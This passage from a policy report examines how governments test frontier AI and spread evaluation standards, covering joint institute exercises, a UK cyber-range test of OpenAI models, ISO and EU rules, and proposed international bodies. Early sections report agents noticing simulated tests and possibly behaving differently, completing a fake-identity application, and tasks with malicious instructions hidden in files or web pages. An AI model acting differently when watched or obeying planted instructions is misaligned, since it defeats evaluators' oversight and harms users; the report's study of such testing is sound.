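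Good elicitation also conflicts with uniform procedure. The simplest way to make two scores comparable is to use identical prompts, but a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. NAAIMES guidance calls for grading every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and still give the same model different instructions.

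Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. During the 2025 exercise, an AI agent that was asked to create a fake identity and submit a government application did so, but remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the English tests alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in which agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do harmful things it would otherwise refuse, while one that thinks it is being watched may behave better than usual. Two institutes running the same tasks might therefore get different results just because one built a more convincing fake website.

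A model can also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. NAAIMES asks testers to report any awareness that a model expresses, but describes measuring unexpressed awareness as an open line of research. For now, no institute can rule out this source of error, and an international standard would not remove it.

### What happened when governments tested together

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The members founded the Network in November 2024 and gave it its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

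Members have published three joint testing exercises. The US, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's part in all three and found no later published exercise.

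The hacking tests described above were half of the July 2025 exercise. Singapore led the other half, in which nine participants (every current member except the United States) studied whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. They translated 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. The rest were harmless but left out something the agent needed to know to act safely, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

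Of the two unnamed models tested, the larger, closed one behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one in 14% to 35%. Safety scores were slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or in every type of task. With 156 tasks and one run per language, a score near the middle of the larger model's range has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

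The disagreements over grading are more useful. Two other AI models graded the tasks alongside people from the participating institutes. One model disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin.

Seah and colleagues trace many of these disagreements to unclear rules. In one task, a user asked an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. People also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Countries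 with different privacy laws could reasonably answer that question differently, and more precise measurement would not settle it.

Translation also introduced errors. Agents use software tools, and translators had to decide which parts of the code to translate. If they translated a customer's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. In the tasks with missing information, graders failed any agent that couldn't use its tools, so some of what looks like unsafe behaviour was an inability to use the tools.

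This half of the exercise was a poor test of whether two countries get the same result, because Singapore ran the main tests itself. The other participants translated the tasks and graded the answers, and France and South Korea ran variations with other models or settings. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, and the division of work was sensible for that purpose. Finding out whether results transfer between countries would require each institute to set up and run the same test on its own.

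Some members may not be able to run the tests themselves. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running models in any of the exercises, though they could not tell whether this was by choice. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks in July 2025, but Singapore ran them using its own scoring tools. Some members have since continued in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea, for example, jointly tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine office tasks, as they report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

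The United States helped lead the pilot. It was absent from the agent exercise, but the hacking tests there used CAISI's version of Cybench, so American methods can evidently spread without American testers taking part. CAISI also hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. But the two software packages the Network recommends for running tests, Inspect and Moonshot, come from Britain and Singapore.

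### What the Network has agreed on

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft American guidance on automated tests, and is meant for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers existing automated tests, mostly tests of what a model can do.

Most of the advice concerns records and checks that would let someone else repeat a test or find out why the results differ. NAAIMES tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, run each question several times, report a margin of error, and keep full logs of what the model received and produced. They should also record the exact versions of the model and test software. If Japan and the United States both kept such records, their testers could compare them and might find, for example, that different limits on reasoning time caused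 a gap in the results.

The document leaves out much of what governments most want to know, including tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. For agents, it mostly refers readers elsewhere. It therefore doesn't cover several of CAISI's main tests, such as those for jailbreaks and agent hijacking. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so members have agreed on how to run some tests but not on what score should worry them. It doesn't oblige members to accept each other's findings.

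Members also have yet to agree on how to test whole AI systems. A bank's app, for example, combines a model with the bank's own instructions, filters and data, and a test of the model alone may miss problems in the rest of the app. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) discusses this question. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

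Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, but would withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests that matter most for security unless a government shares the questions with them privately.

### A British test of two American models

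In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports its tests of three models from the American company OpenAI on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network has strong defences, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. AISI told the models only to take administrative control of the part of the network that holds the fictional company's research.

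Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut one run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

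OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level based on its preliminary evaluations. The British result fits that assessment, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a foreign institute contradicted an American developer.

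The conditions favoured the models in several ways. UK AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was defending the network. UK AISI also left one of Windows' security features off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies use. But the models had no internet access, and UK AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results.

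A wrongly configured router also made the test easier than its designers intended. It let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, when they should have had to break in from outside first. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the models' general ability, but an institute that rebuilt Zero Energy from the original plans would be running a harder test and might get a lower score.

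The comparison between the OpenAI models is more reliable. The fault was in the network, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. UK AISI plans to correct the error in future versions, which will have one starting point outside the network and one inside. It also plans to test other companies' models, but it would need to retest the Astra models on the corrected version before comparing them with those rivals.

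Even with twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate on Zero Energy could be as low as about 74% by the usual statistics. More importantly, all the runs were on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on a different one. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

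Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. The upgrade looks minor on those tasks but enormous on Zero Energy, where Sol never succeeded. The conclusions may differ because Irregular used harder targets, a smaller budget or an earlier version of the model, or because it means something different by "hardened".

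A CAISI test of the same models on a corrected Zero Energy would help settle the matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with both governments' institutes, so access should not be the main difficulty. But CAISI has paused most of its public reports, so outsiders might never see the result. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain is opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries, so governments that want help with testing can ask Britain as well as the United States.

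## How does one country's technical standard become another's?

Governments and companies adopted foreign technical standards long before anyone restricted AI chips. A Brazilian factory may follow a German specification because an international committee approved it, because a German customer insists on it, or because it is the best available. If other governments would adopt American tests for reasons like these (claim 3), the United States would not need chip controls to spread them.

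### Committees where each country has one vote

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva, run it jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country. The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, so neither NIST nor CAISI has a vote.

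A standard begins as a proposal from a member. If enough members support it, a working group of experts writes a draft, which the committee comments on and revises. The draft then goes to national members for a three-month vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, according to ISO. A final vote may follow before publication.

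SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024. If all of them and nobody else voted, a draft would need 26 votes in favour to pass, and ten votes against, just over a quarter, would block it. Neither the United States nor China can therefore pass or block a standard alone.

The United States has some advantages in SC 42. ANSI runs its secretariat, and an American, Wael William Diab, chairs the committee until the end of 2027. China is active too, and in November 2024 a Chinese expert led one of the five main working groups, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee. The Commerce Department's aim of "US dominance" is hard to reconcile with a committee whose Chinese members can slow or weaken an American proposal. But a standard that gets past them has a better chance of acceptance in Beijing and in countries that use Chinese models.

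Developing an ISO standard is slow. An ISO planning guide allows three years by default and two on an accelerated track. SC 42 approved the project for its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in October 2020, and ISO published the standard in December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those dates. Committees typically revise a standard every five years but can do so sooner.

That pace is tolerable for definitions and for management procedures such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should run its AI work. It is much too slow for hacking tests, which can go out of date within a year.

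### Trade law and international standards

ISO standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a reason to use them. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a binding technical rule for a product must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. A rule that follows the standard is also presumed, under Article 2.5, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

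In 2002, Peru won a case against the European Union under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and the EU had to change its rule. European law reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for related species if they added a description such as the fish's origin. If an American testing method became an ISO standard, a country that wrote a conflicting rule could face a similar complaint.

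The agreement has large gaps, however. It covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. It is also unclear which organisations can produce an "international standard". In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a body did not qualify because new countries could join only by invitation. The Network has ten members, so its guidance might fail for the same reason. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

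### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up the committees by doing much of the early drafting itself. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that are as complete as possible before a committee sees them. NIST first asks companies, researchers and others which topics matter most. It then publishes an outline, turns it into a draft, revises the draft after more comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. After that, NIST no longer controls the text and expects the committee to change it.

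The pilot covers testing and the documentation that developers publish about their models and datasets. NIST released a first full draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. Testing is much closer to CAISI's work, but at the end of July NIST had published only an outline on it. The testing draft will be a general framework that does not focus on specific methods, so it would not by itself make two institutes' scores comparable.

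The documentation draft took 16 months from the project's announcement. If NIST submitted it early in 2027 and the committee then needed the usual two or three years, the standard would come out in 2029 or 2030. An advanced draft should save some of that time, but probably not enough for the standard to keep up with new models.

Outsiders help through the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations under its old name, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST reorganised it in 2026 into six task groups, as ExecutiveGov reports:

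- One group works on the zero draft for testing.
- Another develops standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- A third identifies gaps in the science of evaluation.
- A fourth helps to build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.
- A fifth studies misinformation, data leaks and faulty reasoning, with the intelligence agencies' research arm.
- The last shares ways to measure chemical and biological risks.

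The consortium also aims to encourage the use of American AI. That may help it recruit American companies, but it gives foreign standards bodies a reason to be more sceptical of its proposals.

### What could safety institutes contribute?

Standards committees usually know a lot about writing standards but less about frontier models, while government testers know more about the models than about writing standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three ways to combine the two, and judges each by its speed, legitimacy and technical expertise.

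| Who writes the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes in the United States and allied countries | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, possibly with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All the members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Methods for studying how models work inside |

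The three routes can be combined. Allied institutes could agree on a method quickly and submit it to SC 42 later, much as NIST plans to do with its zero drafts. The paper also predicts an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards because of their reputation, especially if those standards become binding in the institutes' own countries.

The Network has made some progress with its best-practice document, but its members have not agreed on safety thresholds, which, according to the paper, a small group of similar countries would be well placed to set. This suggests that committee size is not the only obstacle. Governments may disagree about how much risk to accept, and some may not want to state their limit publicly.

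The institutes would also need larger staffs and, in most countries, a broader mandate. Since each country has only one member in ISO, CAISI would have to work through ANSI, either by advising it or by getting a CAISI expert onto a working group.

### Accepting another country's tests

A country can save time by accepting foreign test results instead of repeating the tests. Under a 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Union, approved American laboratories can test radio equipment for sale in Europe, but they test it against European rules. The manufacturer avoids a second round of testing abroad, and neither side's rules change. A similar agreement for AI might have CAISI checking American models against European requirements, which is not what supporters of American standards want.

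To export its standards this way, Washington would need other governments to accept that a model which passed an American test is safe enough for them. Aviation regulators have come close to that, but they can quickly stop relying on a manufacturer's home regulator if they lose trust in it. For decades they relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing aircraft. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. China and the EU grounded the plane within days of the second crash, before the United States did, and the European regulator made its own assessment before letting it fly again.

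Computer security is a closer comparison. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, countries including the United States, Japan and India accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls. A laboratory tests the product against published requirements, and a national authority checks its work and issues the certificate. Since 2014, members have been required to accept a certificate only if it is at a lower level of assurance or the product was tested against requirements they wrote together. Each government can still insist on its own evaluation at the most demanding levels, where tests for dangerous AI capabilities would belong.

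CAISI issues no certificates, so other countries have nothing comparable to recognise yet.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way European rules spread through companies. The EU sets a strict rule for products sold to its roughly 450 million residents. Foreign companies comply because they want those customers. If a separate version for the rest of the world would cost more than it saved, they follow the European rule everywhere. They may then lobby their own governments to impose it on their competitors.

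In Bradford's account, the EU needs more than a large market for its rules to spread abroad. It also needs officials who can enforce the rules and politicians willing to make them strict. The rules have to apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it difficult or expensive to treat Europe separately from other markets.

Frontier models meet the last condition fairly well. Training a separate model for each market would be extremely expensive, and a safety evaluation done for EU regulators applies equally to the same model in the United States. But developers can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama model that could process images. They can also meet some requirements, such as labelling, only for European users.

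The United States has a big enough market for a "Washington effect", in which companies follow American rules abroad as well, but it has no binding federal rule for them to follow. California's SB 53 could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A federal testing law could go further because most of the leading developers are American. If they had to pass a test before releasing a model anywhere, other countries would receive tested models whether or not they recognised the test.

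### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Every developer must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

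The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the Code in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign can show compliance by following it, while those that don't have to prove compliance some other way. The Code also covers companies' internal organisation. For instance, its safety chapter requires developers to assign four separate responsibilities for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

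The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to all three chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. All five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI have therefore accepted at least the Code's safety chapter, and Meta has no testing agreement with CAISI.

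The companies had reasons besides conviction to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused the Code, so the pressure comes mainly from the Act.

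The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Some concerned the security of advanced models, outside evaluations of them, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

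The EU may still hesitate to go further. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

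### Europe's own standards are late

For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and then checks against the law. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. This presumption gives companies stronger protection than the Code of Practice does.

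In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and most of the work was still unfinished when a later one passed. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional fast track, which lets them skip the final vote on a standard if the first public ballot is favourable. Any comments from that ballot wait until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Critics cited by the law firm CMS say that this weakens the principle of consensus. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman also called for more openness in the drafting, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

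The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October. The Commission had requested it nearly three and a half years earlier.

The delay forced the EU to change the law. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the rules that matter most to frontier developers are already in force.

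The Commission has not yet requested any standards for those models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. This is probably the best opening for American methods in Europe. If NIST or the Network produced a good evaluation standard first and SC 42 approved it, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it instead of writing their own. They already have an agreement with ISO to develop standards together.

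A country might not adopt an existing standard that was written for a different purpose. Europeans wrote EN 18286, for example, even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI. The ISO standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives, whereas the EU AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. A test that American agencies designed around national security could also fail to serve another country's purposes.

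### Who follows whom?

American companies follow European AI rules more than European companies follow American testing standards. OpenAI and Google have duties under EU law, while Mistral, the best-known European developer, has no comparable duty under US law and is not among the five companies with which CAISI has announced agreements.

The comparison looks different for methods. The Network's members, including European ones, have already drawn on CAISI's hacking puzzles and NIST's draft guidance. The Code of Practice was also partly shaped by American companies. It requires developers of the most advanced models to have a safety and security framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such documents by the end of 2023, well before the Code existed.

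Europe has imposed most of the binding duties, and Americans have supplied many of the techniques for meeting them. The United States could have more influence by helping to define what counts as a good evaluation under the EU's AI Act than by offering a rival set of tests. For example, the AI Office could accept a CAISI report as evidence that outsiders had evaluated a model. That would require CAISI to share its reports and the AI Office to trust them.

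### Purchasing rules and contracts

Buyers can require a standard where the law does not. A bank might refuse to buy an AI service unless the supplier has a certificate, and the supplier may then demand one from the company whose model it uses. A requirement can spread this way between companies in several countries without any government taking part.

Public purchasing can also spread a standard. Members of the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement, including the United States, the EU and Japan, must base their technical specifications on international standards where appropriate ones exist. An American testing method would therefore spread further as an ISO standard than as a CAISI document. Federal agencies could also require CAISI's tests when they buy AI, and developers who had already done the testing might then offer the same results to foreign customers.

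The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes interest among close US partners in using government purchasing to reduce their dependence on American companies, though it described the practice as more a risk than a reality in early 2026. It also reports fears that Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems abroad during a diplomatic dispute. An American safety certificate would do little to reassure a buyer with that fear.

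The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 to make such contracts easier to write. Appia will turn broad international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check. It will divide these criteria into modules, so that each company has to meet only the ones relevant to its part of a product (Linux Foundation, 2026).

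Suppose a hospital buys a note-taking app built on an OpenAI model. OpenAI would show that the model met the requirements in the modules for models, and the app's maker would reuse that evidence and have only its own software assessed. The hospital could then see which company had checked what. Reusing the evidence depends on the model behaving in the app much as it did in the original assessment, and the app maker's instructions and data may change how it behaves.

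OpenAI is pursuing several of these routes at once. It helped found Appia and takes part in SC 42 and NIST's consortium. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company hopes that a shared technical language will let national and international institutions trust each other's work. It also wants a stronger CAISI, as part of a network of national institutions that recognise reliable evidence.

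Appia is only partly American. Of its 13 initial members, four are American (Google, Mastercard, Microsoft and OpenAI), and most of the others are European or Japanese, such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric. The initial members did not include Anthropic, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. Nemko Digital, a founding member that is part of a Norwegian testing group, cautions that meeting Appia's criteria does not automatically satisfy the law in any country. The members write the criteria, and some of them sell AI, assessments or insurance, so a regulator would want to check the criteria before relying on them.

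### Copying a useful document

A government can also copy a foreign document it finds useful. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the best American example in AI. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it has four functions. *Govern* means deciding who is responsible for risk and what the rules are. *Map* means working out where a system will be used and whom it could harm. *Measure* means testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* means acting on the most serious ones.

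A hospital that wanted to use AI to read X-rays might put a senior doctor in charge, identify the groups of patients most likely to be misdiagnosed, measure the error rate for each, and keep a radiologist's review wherever the rate was too high. The framework does not specify what rate is too high. This makes it easy for countries with different laws to use, but two countries that adopt it can reach opposite decisions about the same product.

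NIST's framework is free, whereas ISO sells most of its standards. In 2023, Singapore and NIST published a comparison that matches parts of the framework to parts of AI Verify, Singapore's own testing framework. Japan and NIST did the same for Japanese business guidelines in 2024. A company that follows one document can use these comparisons to see how much of the other it has already covered. Both countries kept their own guidance, so they aligned with the American framework without adopting it.

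NIST had earlier success with its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, which Italy used as the basis for a national framework. NIST's reputation for careful technical work is one of the main advantages of American standards, and it depends on foreign governments seeing the agency as independent. In the AI Action Plan of 2025, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. Whatever the merits of those changes, governments that rely on the framework now know that American politics can change it.

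Involving intelligence agencies could do more damage. In 2018 a sister committee of SC 42 dropped two encryption methods that the NSA had designed and proposed as international standards. Experts from several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, had suspected the agency of promoting methods it knew how to break. The NSA denied this, and its designs may have been sound, but it could not persuade enough of the committee. Foreign governments have even less reason to trust the NSA's AI benchmarks, because those are secret.

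## What international regimes have been proposed?

Committees, contracts and copied guidance can spread a testing method, but none of them determines what happens when a frontier model does badly on the test. Since 2023, company leaders, scholars and governments have proposed international regimes for frontier AI. The proposals differ mainly on who tests the models, what the tester can do about a bad result, why a country would join, and what role China would have.

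### OpenAI's forum

OpenAI has changed its proposal several times. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In May, as President Trump arrived in China for talks, Lehane told reporters that the United States could lead such a body and China could be a member. He suggested building it by connecting CAISI with other countries' safety institutes (Fox Business, *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*).

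By June, Lehane was describing a forum for "the different democratic countries." After a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, he said he hoped its standards would help them keep their access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities that he once chaired. Two weeks later, Altman proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times that would give access to the technology to those that followed its rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts, and Altman thought it could also restrain the labs when commercial pressure pushed them to race.

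Altman's offer is a version of claim 5, the trade of American technology for acceptance of American standards. The technology in this case is AI models. The offer is valuable only to the extent that the best American models are better than the Chinese open-weight ones. Checking compliance would also be hard because outsiders see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train models, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium plant.

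In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a narrower plan. Safety institutes would agree on common ways to measure what models can do and how close AI is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They would also agree on how serious an incident must be before a company reports it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* lists the countries in the existing networks that OpenAI would use, including India, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore, but not China. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or approval requirements. It wants the discussions to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

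Governments would give up little by joining that arrangement, and they would get comparable results and earlier warning of incidents. But the testers would have no power over a release. OpenAI's plans for the United States have a similar limit. Its *Public policy agenda* calls for a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in the company's federal blueprint cannot block deployment. The paper also finds that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

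### Hassabis and Amodei would let the tester block a model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. According to the South African news site TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking and biological dangers, and for deception and other risks from AI agents. Once its methods had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats.

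This body would be American, so other countries would not join it. Its influence abroad would come from the size of the American market, much like the Brussels effect. Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, including open-weight ones, but he did not explain how to make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit to testing. A ban could stop American companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but it would do much less to stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.

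Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September Amodei also called for outside evaluators with permanent access to check companies' safety measures.

Unlike Hassabis's voluntary phase, a law would bind companies that dislike the tests. But an agency needs enough experts to use its power well. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and an AI agency grown from a centre as small as CAISI would face similar pressure to delegate testing to AI companies.

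### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Six days earlier, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had promised a voluntary effort "with or without government support". The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. None of them appears to have announced a launch since, so SAFA still appears to be a plan.

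*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes that plan in detail, drawing on The Information's reporting. It says the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and had drafted an order. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards first.

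SAFA would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting incidents, and spell out how companies should keep the safety promises they have already made. The founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. Some of them think CAISI lacks the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, but they have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. The founders do not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of assessments.

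*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this body is also modeled on FINRA. The resemblance is weak so far. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government commission must approve most of its rules. A voluntary body without government oversight would have no comparable power over a company that ignored its standards or left.

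SAFA could still affect other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models in many countries, so if there were a common format for incident reports, foreign regulators could ask for it. Accreditation could matter sooner, because the companies that signed the White House accord will soon need external auditors, and no common scheme shows which auditors are competent to judge a frontier model.

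### Certifying countries instead of companies

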